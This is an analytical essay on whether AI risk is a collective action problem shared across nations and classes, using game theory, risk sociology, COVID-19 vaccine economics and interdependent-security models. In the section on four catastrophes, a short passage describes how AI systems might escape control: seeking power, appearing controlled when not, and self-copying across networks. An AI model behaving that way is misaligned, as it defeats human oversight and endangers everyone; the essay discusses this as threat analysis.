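# Is AI Risk a Collective Action Problem Shared Across Nations and Social Classes?

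## What a collective action problem is, and when a risk counts as shared

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) worry about failures large enough to harm people in every country. Many people think that if a company in one country released an AI system that nobody could control, it would matter very little where you live or what you own. They conclude that the world needs common rules, because everyone's safety depends on everyone else's precautions. A group of scientists made this argument in a statement that appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, writing that the global nature of the risks "makes it necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good."

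The step combines a claim about who would be hurt with a claim about how people behave. The first can be true when the second is false, because a catastrophe could threaten everyone while those able to cause it already have ample reason to prevent it. Economics and game theory (the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide) provide terms for distinguishing the two claims.

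### The basic terms

A collective action problem is a situation in which each party, acting in its own interest, helps produce a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached together. The classic account is the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which argues that people with a common interest often fail to act on it because each can enjoy the result without contributing. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the idea famous in "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968) with the example of herders who each gain by adding another animal to a common pasture, until they ruin it. The damage each herder does to the others' grazing is an externality, which is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who acts.

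A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves just as much for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) sorts goods by these two properties. A stable climate has both. Ocean fish have only the first, since once one boat catches a fish, no other boat can. A satellite network has only the second, because it can serve any number of users but its owner can lock out those who do not pay.

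AI safety may resemble the climate in this respect. Blomquist and colleagues argue that a company that makes its systems safer bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to people who paid nothing. Companies and states may therefore free-ride, leaving the spending to others and enjoying the result. Blomquist and colleagues also allow for an exception, taken from Olson, in which a few powerful states may form a "privileged group" with enough resources and enough at stake to supply a public good whatever others do.

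The economist Scott Barrett expresses the exception as an inequality in the opening chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). The inequality concerns a good that the world either has or lacks, and that costs C. B₁ is the benefit to the country that gains most from it, B₂ the benefit to the next, and so on down to B_N.

- If B₁ > C, somebody will probably supply the good, since one country would gain by paying for all of it.
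- If B₁ < C < B₁ + B₂ + … + B_N, no country gains by paying alone, although together they would come out ahead.

Polio vaccine met the first condition, with the United States as country 1. Rich countries had a reason to pay for protection against polio because it threatened them too. Vaccines against tropical diseases that spare rich countries generally do not meet the condition, and Barrett cites an estimate that in 2000 only 10% of the world's research funds went to the 90% of the disease burden that falls on the poorest people. The contrast matters for AI because a danger that reaches the powerful can strengthen their incentive to prevent it, though people often infer the opposite from the word "shared".

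### Two games

Barrett's chapter also gives a simple example of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, though both sides prefer both cooperating to neither cooperating. The United States and Canada share the Great Lakes, and each can cut its pollution or keep polluting. In the table, 4 is a country's best outcome and 1 is its worst, and the United States' number comes first.

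| | Canada cuts pollution | Canada pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| United States cuts pollution | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States pollutes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Canada cuts its pollution, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by polluting and 3 by cutting. If Canada pollutes, the United States gets 2 by polluting and 1 by cutting. The United States does better by polluting in both cases, and so does Canada, so both pollute and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by cutting. Barrett (1999) wrote that this is fatal to the collective good when the players meet only once and there is no higher authority.

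Two countries can solve a collective action problem over pollution with a treaty in which each promises to cut its pollution as long as the other does. The threat to resume polluting is believable because a country whose partner cheats is better off polluting too. The threat is weaker with more countries involved, because resuming pollution to punish one cheat then hurts all the countries that do the punishing. When the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, the others went ahead without it.

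In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each side wants to cooperate if the other does and to refuse if the other refuses. For example, two neighbouring countries might consider moving their trucks to a cleaner fuel. Trucks cross the border and need filling stations on both sides, so switching alone would be a costly mistake, though it would give the other country slightly cleaner air.

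| | Neighbour switches | Neighbour keeps old fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Home country switches | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Home country keeps old fuel | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now the best reply is to copy the other side. The countries can still get stuck at 2, 2 if they lack confidence in each other, but once both have switched, neither wants to go back. Barrett argues that an agreement on climate technology may need no enforcement if adoption by enough countries makes adoption worthwhile for the rest.

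Writers disagree about which of the two games better describes the AI race, in which companies or states speed up development for fear that a rival will get there first. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, argues for the prisoner's dilemma, and a reply is titled *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*.

People disagree about AI and collective action partly because they define the term differently. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) limits social dilemmas to cases where no one has an individual incentive to cooperate. This includes the prisoner's dilemma but excludes the assurance game, in which a party has every incentive to cooperate if it trusts the other to do so. The textbook chapter *Collective Action Problems* uses a broader definition that covers any case in which rational agents together produce an outcome none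 of them wants. In *Collective action on artificial intelligence*, de Neufville and Baum (2021) define collective action more broadly still, as any actions of two or more agents that combine to achieve a result. Making AI safe is obviously collective action in this last sense, because many people contribute to it, but that does not establish whether their self-interest will lead to a bad outcome.

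### Exposure and incentives

Two tests separate the claim that a risk is shared from the claim that it is a collective action problem. A risk meets the first test, common exposure, if everyone loses when the catastrophe happens and nobody can buy or fight their way out. The second test is whether there is an incentive gap, a difference between the precaution a party takes in its own interest and the precaution the whole group would want it to take. Four everyday cases cover the possible combinations.

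| Case | Common exposure? | Incentive gap? |
|---|---|---|
| A plane whose pilot shares the passengers' fate | Yes | Little |
| Overfishing | Yes | Yes |
| A factory that pollutes a town downstream | No | Yes |
| A skier's own risk | No | No |

A pilot who neglects the instruments dies with the passengers. There is an externality here, and a large one, since nearly all the lives that depend on the pilot's care belong to other people. The gap is small all the same, and some invented numbers show why. Say that 200 people are aboard, the pilot included, and that each would value avoiding death at $5 million. A check that lowers the chance of a crash by one in a million is then worth $5 to the pilot and $1,000 to everyone aboard. If the check costs the pilot $3 worth of trouble, self-interest is enough. If it costs $100, the pilot skips it and the passengers would have wanted it. The gap consists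 of the precautions whose cost lies between those two values, and most of what a pilot does in the air to avoid a crash costs very little next to his own life. (The airline's owners, who set the maintenance budget, are usually on the ground. For them the answer may well differ.)

Fishing boats are in a worse position. Each boat keeps the whole value of an extra catch, while the damage to the stock is spread across the fleet, and if the stock collapses they all lose. Limiting access would solve this, but Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods points out that international law does not permit exclusion on the high seas, even where it is technically feasible. Whether the exposure is shared also depends on whom one counts, because a collapse harms everyone who fishes that stock but hardly affects a country that eats no fish.

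A factory owner who lives upstream loses nothing when the factory pollutes the river, while the town downstream bears all the harm. This need not be a collective action problem. Cleaning up the river makes the town better off and the factory worse off, so unless the town offers to pay, they have no alternative that both prefer to the present situation. A skier who leaves the marked slope alone, with nobody below, bears the whole cost of a bad decision, so there is no collective problem to correct.

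People who go straight from "AI could kill us all" to "we need international rules" treat AI like the fishery. They may be right, but everyone on the plane shares a risk too, and there it makes the pilot more careful. To support their conclusion, they also need to show a gap between what is best for each actor and what is best for everyone.

### How separate efforts add up

A collective action problem also depends on how the parties' efforts combine. With a summation good, the total effort counts. The climate is the standard example, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. With a weakest-link good, supply depends on the smallest effort. Eradicating a disease requires every country's effort, because a disease that survives in one country can return to all the others. With a best-shot good, only the largest effort counts. If one country deflects an asteroid,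 it saves everybody, and failed attempts add nothing.

Barrett (2007), in *Why Cooperate?*, uses asteroids, polio and climate change to show that the incentive to supply a global public good depends on the kind of good. For example, Anomaly (2009) notes in his review of the book that a country as small as Monaco emits too little greenhouse gas for its cooperation to affect the climate much, whereas polio can be eradicated only if every country takes part.

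The economist Jack Hirshleifer, who introduced the terms "weakest link" and "best shot" into this literature, later tested the theory in the laboratory with Glenn Harrison. The theory predicts that free-riding should be lowest with a weakest-link good, because anyone who slackens reduces the supply for everyone, including themselves, and highest with a best-shot good, because one person's effort makes the others' unnecessary. Harrison and Hirshleifer report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* that their experiments strongly confirmed both predictions. Barrett's view that somebody would probably deal with the asteroid is consistent with this result if one country stands to lose more than the whole defence costs, because that country will pay and protect the world even though the rest free-ride. But if several countries could each afford the defence,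 each may wait for another to pay, and Anomaly expects best-shot goods to be undersupplied for that reason.

Countries can succeed in providing one public good and fail to provide another of the same kind. Protection of the ozone layer and protection of the climate are both summation goods, but the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals succeeded and the Kyoto Protocol failed. According to Anomaly, Barrett attributes the difference to treaty design. Montreal threatened trade sanctions against countries that stayed out, while Kyoto applied to only 38 wealthy countries and required nothing of more than 150 others. Anomaly thinks this explanation is incomplete, because substitutes for the chemicals were cheap while substitutes for fossil fuels were expensive, and higher energy prices take a larger share of a poor household's budget. The cost of a precaution, and who pays it, may explain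 as much as the design of the treaty.

Barrett's full scheme has five categories. It adds coordination, where countries need only do the same thing (as with standards for measuring time), and mutual restraint, where they need to refrain from something (as with nuclear testing). AI Impacts (2016), a research group, applied the scheme to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, and assumed that governments would lead its development. It classed working out how to control such a system as a best-shot good, which some government would probably try seriously to supply if there were no race. It classed not seizing the benefits for one's own country or faction as mutual restraint, which it considered much harder to secure. Companies, not governments, have built the leading systems so far, but the separation is still useful because AI safety includes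 both problems that one laboratory could solve for everyone and restraints that a single laboratory could undermine.

Anomaly also warns against applying the concept of a public good too broadly. He objects to Barrett's treatment of a ban on genetic enhancement as a global public good. He writes that it is unclear how many people across the world have an informed opinion on the matter, or any opinion at all, and that Barrett's case relies on a few pessimistic predictions and a moralistic idea of what is good for the public. He argues that a public good has to be something people actually desire, not just something a moral theory says they ought to desire. Avoiding human extinction easily passes that test, but "beneficial AI" may not, because people disagree about what would benefit them.

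### A classification for AI

De Neufville and Baum sort the cases that AI presents by three questions. The main one, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, is whether individual and group interests diverge, as in a prisoner's dilemma or an adversarial competition, or converge, as when developers would all gain from a common platform. The second is whether anyone can restrict access to the good and whether use depletes it. De Neufville (2021), in his own summary of the paper, adds that interests are easiest to align where suppliers can limit access to those who pay and use does not deplete the good. The third question is whether success depends on one actor or many.

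The paper pays special attention to races. A race might bring useful AI sooner, but it becomes dangerous when a competitor's interest in speed conflicts with the general interest in safety. The paper considers government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by the community concerned as remedies, and argues that none is likely to be enough alone.

This classifies incentives. It helps to find the gap, but it doesn't establish who would be harmed if the gap led to disaster, because that depends on the disaster.

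### The catastrophes in question

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population across a wide area but allows eventual recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. Four dangers that could reach one or both of those levels recur in arguments about shared AI risk, and they differ in how far they meet the exposure test:

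- Loss of control: AI systems act against human interests, and people can no longer correct or stop them.
- AI-aided biological attack: someone uses AI to design or produce a pathogen and releases it.
- War: states fight over AI, for instance because one fears that a rival is about to gain a decisive lead, or fight with weapons that AI has made more destructive.
- Concentration of power: a small group uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else, and so escapes the harm that it does to them.

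## Who would be harmed: countries and income groups compared

A catastrophe can reach every country and still kill ten times as many people in one as in another. Common exposure requires wide reach, but it also requires that nobody can use money or force to escape. A country that spends enough to cut its death rate to a tenth of its neighbour's has mostly escaped, even though it suffers too. Countries and households need separate answers, because rich countries have poor people and most poor countries have a few residents who could afford to leave at short notice.

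### Four catastrophes

Extinction would harm every country and income group because it would leave no survivors, but it is debatable whether losing control of AI would lead to extinction. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes several ways in which control could fail. A system might pursue a flawed objective to an extreme, or its goals might drift as its surroundings change. It might seek power because power helps with many other goals, or appear to be under control when it is not. A system that can copy itself across networks can act wherever there are computers, so the harm would not stop at a border. Some wealthy people might survive longer, in bunkers for instance, but a system more capable than any government could wait them out.

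Unlike extinction, a loss of control that leaves people alive could harm some countries far more than others. If AI systems ran most of the economy and ignored human wishes, people in a country with its own farms and power stations might live far better than people in one that imports its food and fuel. Neither extinction nor this kind of loss of control has happened, so the evidence consists mainly of arguments about how very capable systems would behave, along with observations of weaker ones. We are much less sure that extinction would happen than that it would affect everyone.

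Infections grow exponentially, so Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a single attack with an engineered pathogen could spread to the whole world before anyone had an effective defence. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people already have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and note that the cost of gene synthesis, which makes custom biological material, halves about every 15 months. In their view, the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people able to start one, and AI assistants could multiply that number many times over.

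The omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection and sequencing. These are among the richest places in the world, so wealth evidently does little to keep a fast virus out. Wealth helps more once the virus has arrived, because it pays for hospital beds, oxygen and the chance to stay at home. It also mattered before there were vaccines. In the influenza pandemic of 1918–20, India lost roughly one person in twenty, while Denmark lost fewer than one in a hundred. An attacker might design a pathogen deadlier than influenza. The advantage of the rich would presumably shrink as the pathogen became more lethal and left less time to prepare, but how much is a guess, because the evidence comes from natural pandemics.

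Cyberattacks on power or payment systems are usually more local. Grey and Segerie write that AI-generated malware could cripple a nation's financial systems or critical infrastructure, and most such attacks would probably affect only one country. Harm can still spread through shared software. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Russian military hackers aimed at Ukraine, disrupted the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. A larger failure would also spread through trade, because countries that depended on the damaged one would run short of fuel, medicine or grain.

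Wealth can make a country more vulnerable at first, but it also helps with recovery. A country where everyone pays by card loses more in the first few days than one where people carry cash, and a city with electric pumps runs out of water sooner than a village with a well. But rich countries have more engineers and spare equipment, and can borrow more easily to buy what they need abroad. Within any country, a family with savings and stored food can wait for repairs, while a family that lives on daily wages cannot. The evidence about single attacks is good, but a simultaneous failure across the world is much more speculative, partly because countries run different systems.

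A war between AI powers would harm those powers first. A country's strength may deter an attack, but it also gives an enemy more reason to strike first. A small neutral country might escape the fighting but still suffer the effects of a nuclear war, in which soot from burning cities could block sunlight, cool the climate and ruin harvests far from any target. A rich food exporter such as Australia would then fare comparatively well, while people in a poor country that imports its grain could starve even if their country took no part in the war. Scientists still disagree about how severe the cooling would be.

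Such a war could also start without anyone choosing it. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that accidents in automated warfare could escalate before people can intervene, and they recall how close the world came to nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. American warships dropped low-explosive depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, and its crew, out of radio contact, did not know whether a world war had begun. The captain and the political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's commander, happened to be aboard and talked the captain out of it.

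| Catastrophe | How harm travels | What wealth or strength changes | Common exposure? | How sure anyone can be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction through loss of control | Wherever AI systems can act | At most, how long people survive | Yes, by definition | Sure that all would lose, unsure that it would happen |
| Engineered pandemic | Infection, then disrupted trade | Medical care, isolation, early vaccines | Partly, and more so for a deadlier and faster pathogen | Good evidence on natural pandemics only |
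| Failure of power or payment systems | Shared software, then shortages of imports | Speed of repair, though digital economies lose more at first | Usually not | Good evidence on single attacks, little on a worldwide failure |
| War between AI powers | Weapons, then lost trade and harvests | Strength may deter or attract attack; food supplies and distance protect | Partly, and most nearly in a large nuclear war | Little evidence, and a dispute about the climate effects |

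Concentration of power, the other danger that writers on shared AI risk often mention, would not harm everyone, because the people who seize control would gain from it.

### Does catastrophe erase class?

The debate about shared catastrophe is older than the current worries about AI. In *Risk Society* (1986, English translation 1992), the German sociologist Ulrich Beck argued that industrial society had organised its conflicts around the distribution of goods, and that a new society was forming around the "bads" that industry produces as side effects. He wrote that "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic." *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?* (Mythen, 2005) lists healthcare, employment and wealth among Beck's goods, and environmental damage, terrorism and nuclear accidents among his bads. It explains that goods protect some people and leave others exposed, while bads tend to affect everyone.

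Beck also described a boomerang effect, in which hazards return to the people who produce them or profit from them. For example, rich countries exported pesticides to poor ones and then ate the residues in imported fruit. He knew that poor people usually live closest to the factories, and he wrote that risks, unlike wealth, gather at the bottom of society. But he expected this pattern to lose its importance as hazards grew, because people cannot escape pollution of the whole atmosphere by moving away from a factory.

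The sociologist Dean Curran accepts that modern societies produce more and more hazards, but in *Risk society and the distribution of bads* (2013) he rejects Beck's claim that an egalitarian distribution of risks will replace the hierarchy of class. Curran argues that Beck treats risk as one undifferentiated catastrophe, when most hazards come in degrees and money reduces their severity. A review of Curran's later book, published by LSE (2017), also identifies Beck's neglect of gradations as one of the main differences between the two.

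Curran thinks that class matters more as hazards grow, which a hypothetical example can illustrate. If pollution costs an unprotected household $1,000 a year in illness and lost work, a rich household might avoid 80% of that by living upwind and filtering its air, while a poor household can avoid none of it. The rich household then loses $800 a year less than the poor one. If pollution becomes ten times worse, both households lose more, and the gap between them grows to $8,000. This would stop being true only if the hazard became so severe that money no longer reduced the harm at all.

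Curran (2015), in *Risk and Contemporary Inequality*, applies the argument to climate change and financial crises. He writes that their effects are highly unequal, though people once saw them as egalitarian threats to "our common future".

The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty (2009) took a position closer to Beck's in his essay *The Climate of History*. He argued that critiques of capitalism were still necessary but no longer sufficient, because global warming threatens conditions that every human society depends on. Agriculture began after the last ice age, when temperatures settled into a range that suited grasses such as wheat and barley. Capitalism and socialism both depend on that range, and neither created it. He concluded that rich people, who can usually escape an economic crisis, would find "no lifeboats" in the climate crisis, citing drought in Australia and fires in wealthy neighbourhoods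 of California.

The examples are weaker than the argument. Rich people can lose their houses when a wealthy neighbourhood burns, but many of them have insurance and somewhere else to go, which is roughly a lifeboat. Chakrabarty granted in the same passage that climate change would worsen inequality and that some people would gain temporarily at the expense of others. His claim is therefore best read as being about the long run, or about warming severe enough to destroy the conditions for organised human life.

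In *The geology of mankind?* (2014), the human ecologists Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg rejected the idea of a common human fate. They argued that humankind in general neither created the fossil economy nor upholds it, and that nobody can understand the ecological crisis while ignoring inequalities within the species. They also disputed the claim that the rich and privileged would have no lifeboats, replying that they would have them for as long as human societies existed. Bangladesh and the Netherlands both face rising seas, but Bangladesh cannot afford the sea defences that the Netherlands has.

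Chakrabarty (2014), in *Climate and Capital*, accepts that about a fifth of humanity is responsible for most emissions so far, but argues that warming depends on the quantity of greenhouse gas, not on whether its distribution was just. He imagines a world with the same number of people and the same cheap fossil fuel, but with wealth spread evenly. That world would be fairer, but it would have reached a climate crisis sooner, because poor people in the real world consume and emit little.

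This answers the charge about who caused the problem better than it answers the point about lifeboats. The physical processes may not depend on wealth, but protection from them, such as a sea wall, costs money. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, though, once the time horizon is clear. Malm and Hornborg are right for as long as there are functioning societies in which money can buy protection, while Chakrabarty is right about a disaster that ends those societies.

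AI catastrophes divide in the same way. Extinction through loss of control fits Beck's theory better than smog does. His boomerang effect reaches the developers, their investors and the heads of state who encouraged them, and Curran's gradations disappear because everyone suffers the same result. The harm from a pandemic or a power failure comes in degrees, so Curran's account and that of Malm and Hornborg fit better, at least until the harm overwhelms every defence. War has elements of both, since it can hit the powerful first while hunger kills poor people in countries that had no say in it.

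Malm and Hornborg's complaint about "humankind" also applies to any AI catastrophe, because a handful of companies in a few countries build the most capable systems. Everyone could die from a danger that very few people created, and Chakrabarty's distinction helps separate the question of who is at risk from the question of who created the risk.

### What happened with COVID-19

COVID-19 is the best recent evidence of how a worldwide biological danger affects rich and poor countries. The World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic. High-income countries had 15% of these excess deaths, close to their share of the world's population. Middle-income countries had 81% and low-income countries only 4%.

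Rich countries probably had a large advantage against COVID-19 that these figures don't show. Their share of deaths was roughly proportional to their population, which appears to support Beck, but their populations are much older, and the disease was far more dangerous to the old than to the young. If wealth had made no difference, rich countries should have had considerably more than their proportional share of deaths, and the poorest countries considerably less. The figures for poor countries are also the least reliable, because many of those countries do not record most deaths.

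Access to vaccines was unequal. Wealthy countries initially stockpiled enough for three times their populations, according to *The Economic Case for Global Vaccinations* (Çakmaklı, Demiralp and colleagues, 2021). At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose, and in August 2022 a third of the world was still unvaccinated.

Çakmaklı and colleagues, a group of economists, asked what this inequality would cost the countries that got vaccines first. They started from a real case in January 2021, when Germany asked Taiwan for help with a shortage of semiconductor chips for its car industry, and Taiwan asked Germany for help obtaining vaccines. German car makers could lose production because workers in Taiwan were ill, even if every worker in Germany was healthy.

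The economists built a model of 65 countries with 35 industries in each, connected by data on who buys inputs from whom. They simulated infections with a standard epidemic model, which divides people into the susceptible, the infected and the recovered. Illness reduced the number of people working, especially in jobs that require close contact and cannot move online, and it changed what consumers bought. When severe cases exceeded a country's intensive-care capacity, the simulated country went into lockdown. Vaccination ended these shocks inside a country, but a vaccinated country could still run short of imported parts and lose foreign customers.

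In the version of February 2021, Çakmaklı and colleagues assumed that manufacturers could not replace a missing input with more of another. These were their estimates for 2021 with the international supply chains included:

| Scenario | World loss | Rich countries' share of it | Rich countries' loss (% of GDP) | Poorer countries' loss (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich countries vaccinate everyone at once, poorer countries nobody; no lockdowns | $4.3 trillion | 37% | 2.3% | 13.3% |
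| The same, with lockdowns | $6.1 trillion | 42% | 3.8% | 17.6% |
| Rich countries finish by mid-2021, poorer countries reach half their people by the end of the year; lockdowns | $3.8 trillion | 49% | 2.7% | 9.4% |

Most of the damage to rich countries came through supply chains. Their loss in the middle scenario was $2.6 trillion, but it fell to about $200 billion when the economists left out trade in inputs.

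Şebnem Kalemli-Özcan, one of the economists, told Maryland Today that wealthier nations "have just as much to lose" as less developed ones (*COVID Vaccination Delays May Cost Global Economy Trillions, Research Finds*, 2021). That is nearly true in dollars for the last scenario, where the rich countries lost $1.86 trillion and the poorer ones $1.91 trillion. But the poorer countries lost three and a half times as large a share of their income, so the claim is badly wrong by that measure. A dollar also matters more to a poorer person, and the model does not count deaths.

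The numbers fell sharply when the group revised the paper in July 2024, using estimates of how easily firms can switch between suppliers. In the new main scenario, where rich countries vaccinate only their own people, world output falls by nearly 1% and rich countries bear 15% of the loss. If they also send poorer countries enough vaccine for a number of people equal to half the rich countries' population, their own losses fall by 70% and the world's fall by half. A slower programme that reaches half the people in low-income countries by the end of 2021 reduces the world's loss by only 12%.

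Çakmaklı and colleagues describe the faster programme as a 178% return on investment for wealthy countries. That figure is the gross ratio, $338 billion of losses divided by a vaccine bill of $190 billion. After subtracting the bill, the profit is 78%, which is still excellent if the model is right.

The model's estimates call for caution because it uses American spending patterns to predict how consumers in the other 64 countries respond to infection, and its trade data are from 2015. It also assumes that a country's troubles end once it is fully vaccinated, which omicron showed to be too optimistic. That assumption probably makes the estimated cost to rich countries too low, because it leaves out new variants that get past their vaccines. The comparison between the two versions suggests more firmly that the rich countries' share of the damage depends heavily on assumptions about trade.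 Both groups lose something in every version, and the poorer countries always lose more.

### "No one is safe until everyone is safe"

Officials at the World Health Organization and Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, repeated this slogan throughout the pandemic. It was right that infection abroad could harm a vaccinated country. The harm came through supply chains, as the economists calculated, and through variants such as omicron, which scientists in southern Africa were the first to report. (Variants came from rich countries too. Alpha emerged in England.)

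The slogan wrongly implied that safety is all or nothing. If that were literally true, a country would have gained nothing by vaccinating its own people first, but early vaccination saved a great many lives in the countries that could get it. Rich countries bought early access and became much safer while most people in the poorest countries were still waiting. Rich countries would have been even better off if the others had not had to wait so long.

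It also gave people in rich countries a somewhat odd reason to help. Elderly people and health workers in countries without vaccines needed them most, and their need did not depend on what a shortage of car parts might cost Germany. An appeal to self-interest can raise money that an appeal to fairness would not, but it weakens whenever donors find they are already fairly safe.

Even where the appeal to self-interest was sound, it applied to the rich countries as a group. Suppose that the country with the most to gain would have received a quarter of the $338 billion, or about $85 billion. It would not have paid the $190 billion bill alone, though the group would have gained much more than it spent. Barrett's inequality describes this situation, so COVID-19 had an incentive gap even though exposure to it was far from equal.

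## What a precaution is worth when others can undo it

During the COVID-19 pandemic, vaccination protected a country less while infections continued abroad. Economists call this interdependent security, a situation in which one party's carelessness can undo another's precautions. It matters for AI because a company that tests its systems thoroughly may still suffer a catastrophe caused by a careless rival.

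The standard model comes from airline baggage security. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie. Someone had checked in the bag containing it with another airline in Malta, and the bag went through Frankfurt and London without further inspection. Pan Am would have lost the plane even if it had searched every bag its own passengers checked in. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) asked how much an airline in this position has reason to spend on searching bags.

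### Two airlines

Suppose an airline can pay c per trip for a system that searches every bag it checks in. Without the system, there is a chance p that one of those bags contains a bomb that destroys the airline's plane, a loss of L. If a second airline has no such system, there is also a chance q that it passes on a bag containing a bomb that destroys the same plane. The first airline has no time to search bags arriving from other airlines, so it can remove the risk p but not q.

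If the second airline searches its bags, the decision is easy. The system costs c and saves an expected loss of pL, so it pays whenever c is below pL. If the second airline is careless, the first has to compare two totals:

- With the system, it pays c and still expects to lose qL.
- Without the system, it expects to lose pL to its own bags, and a further qL on the trips when its own bags have not already destroyed the plane. The total is pL + (1 − p)qL.

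The system is the cheaper choice if c + qL < pL + (1 − p)qL, which simplifies to c < pL(1 − q). The neighbour's carelessness reduces the value of the system from pL to pL(1 − q), where 1 − q is the chance that the neighbour does not send a bomb. When the neighbour does send one, the plane explodes whatever the first airline does, so its own searches save nothing.

This result depends on the fact that a plane can explode only once. If two bombs did twice the damage of one, the system would save pL whatever the neighbour did. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the reasoning to other events that either happen or don't, such as death, bankruptcy and a nuclear meltdown. Whenever such an event depends partly on chance and partly on other people's care, it can be sensible for each party to neglect precautions because the others do.

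Kunreuther and Heal give an example in which p is 0.2, q is 0.1, L is 1,000 and the system costs 185. The table shows each airline's expected cost, so lower numbers are better. The first airline's cost is listed first.

| | Second airline searches | Second airline does not |
|---|---|---|
| First airline searches | 185, 185 | 285, 200 |
| First airline does not | 200, 285 | 280, 280 |

Each airline prefers to search if the other does, paying 185 instead of 200, and prefers not to if the other doesn't, paying 280 instead of 285. This is an assurance game. Both would much rather pay 185 than 280, but an airline can pay 185 only if the other searches too.

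### More neighbours

With several careless neighbours, a precaution helps only if none of them causes the loss. The chance of that is 1 − q multiplied by itself once for each neighbour. With n parties, all careless except one, the precaution therefore pays only if

c < pL(1 − q)^(n−1).

Kunreuther and Heal derive this condition for a computer network, where a virus that enters through one machine can then damage all the others. Airlines are better off, because a bomb that explodes on one plane cannot explode on another, and a bag from a careless airline could go to any of the others. With ten airlines and the numbers above, the most a lone careful airline should pay falls from 200 to about 181. With ten computers it falls to about 77, and it approaches zero as the network grows.

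The incentive for airlines never disappears in this way. Even if careless airlines passed every bomb on and there were very many of them, about 37% of the incentive would remain. (Heal and Kunreuther give the figure as 63%, but by the formula in the earlier paper that is the share lost.)

Their closest example to a shared catastrophe is the bankruptcy of a whole firm. Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank, collapsed because of positions that one trader, Nick Leeson, took in its Singapore branch. A careful manager in London could not have saved the bank by limiting the risks in her own division. If she had suspected what other branches were doing, she would have had less reason to turn down risky deals.

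### A catastrophe that hits everyone

The model needs one change to fit an AI catastrophe to which everyone is exposed. If one careless developer's system causes extinction, every developer suffers the loss at once, so q equals p. The condition becomes c < pL(1 − p)^(n−1).

An invented example shows how this affects incentives. Eleven parties could each cause the catastrophe. Each has a 10% chance of doing so unless it pays for a precaution that removes the chance, and each loses 100 if the catastrophe happens. The private return in the table is the amount by which a party reduces its own expected loss by taking the precaution. The return to the group is eleven times as large because the precaution reduces every party's expected loss by the same amount.

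| Careless parties among the other ten | Chance that none of them causes the catastrophe | Private return | Return to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 110 |
| 3 | 73% | 7.3 | 80 |
| 6 | 53% | 5.3 | 58 |
| 7 | 48% | 4.8 | 53 |
| 10 | 35% | 3.5 | 38 |

If the precaution costs 5, there are two stable outcomes: either everyone is careful or everyone is careless. Taking the precaution gains a party 10 when all the others are careful, which is enough to keep it careful, but only 3.5 when all the others are careless, which is too little to make it start. Every party much prefers the careful outcome, because if all are careless, the chance of catastrophe is 69% and each has an expected loss of 69. The parties need confidence that the others will be careful, and once they have it, nobody has to force them.

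If the precaution costs 20, no party will take it, because the party that pays gets back at most 10. Yet even when nobody else is careful, one party's care is worth 38 to the group, nearly twice its cost. All eleven would rather pay 20 each than each face an expected loss of 69. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust won't solve it, because a party certain that the other ten will be careful still saves 10 by being careless.

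The example contains two obstacles to taking care. First, a party receives only an eleventh of the benefit of its own care, however the others behave, just as a pilot receives a small share of the benefit of checking a plane's instruments. Second, other parties' carelessness reduces the total benefit of that care, both to the party and to the group.

How much other parties' carelessness reduces the benefit of a precaution depends on how dangerous they are, and 10% each is a high figure. At 1% each, a careful party's return would be 1 if all ten others were careful and 0.9 if none were. There would be two stable outcomes only if the precaution cost between 0.9 and 1. General neglect would still be a problem at costs between 1 and about 10, where all the parties would gain from being careful together but none would be careful alone. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is possible but unlikely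 should therefore worry less about rivals undoing a company's precautions and more about the company receiving only a small share of the benefit.

The calculation also treats the parties' failures as independent, which may be too optimistic for AI. Developers train similar systems by similar methods, so a flaw that one developer misses could well be in several systems at once. In the extreme case where all careless developers fail on the same occasions, a single careless neighbour makes a precaution worthless, because the neighbour's system causes any catastrophe that the careful developer's system would have caused without the precaution.

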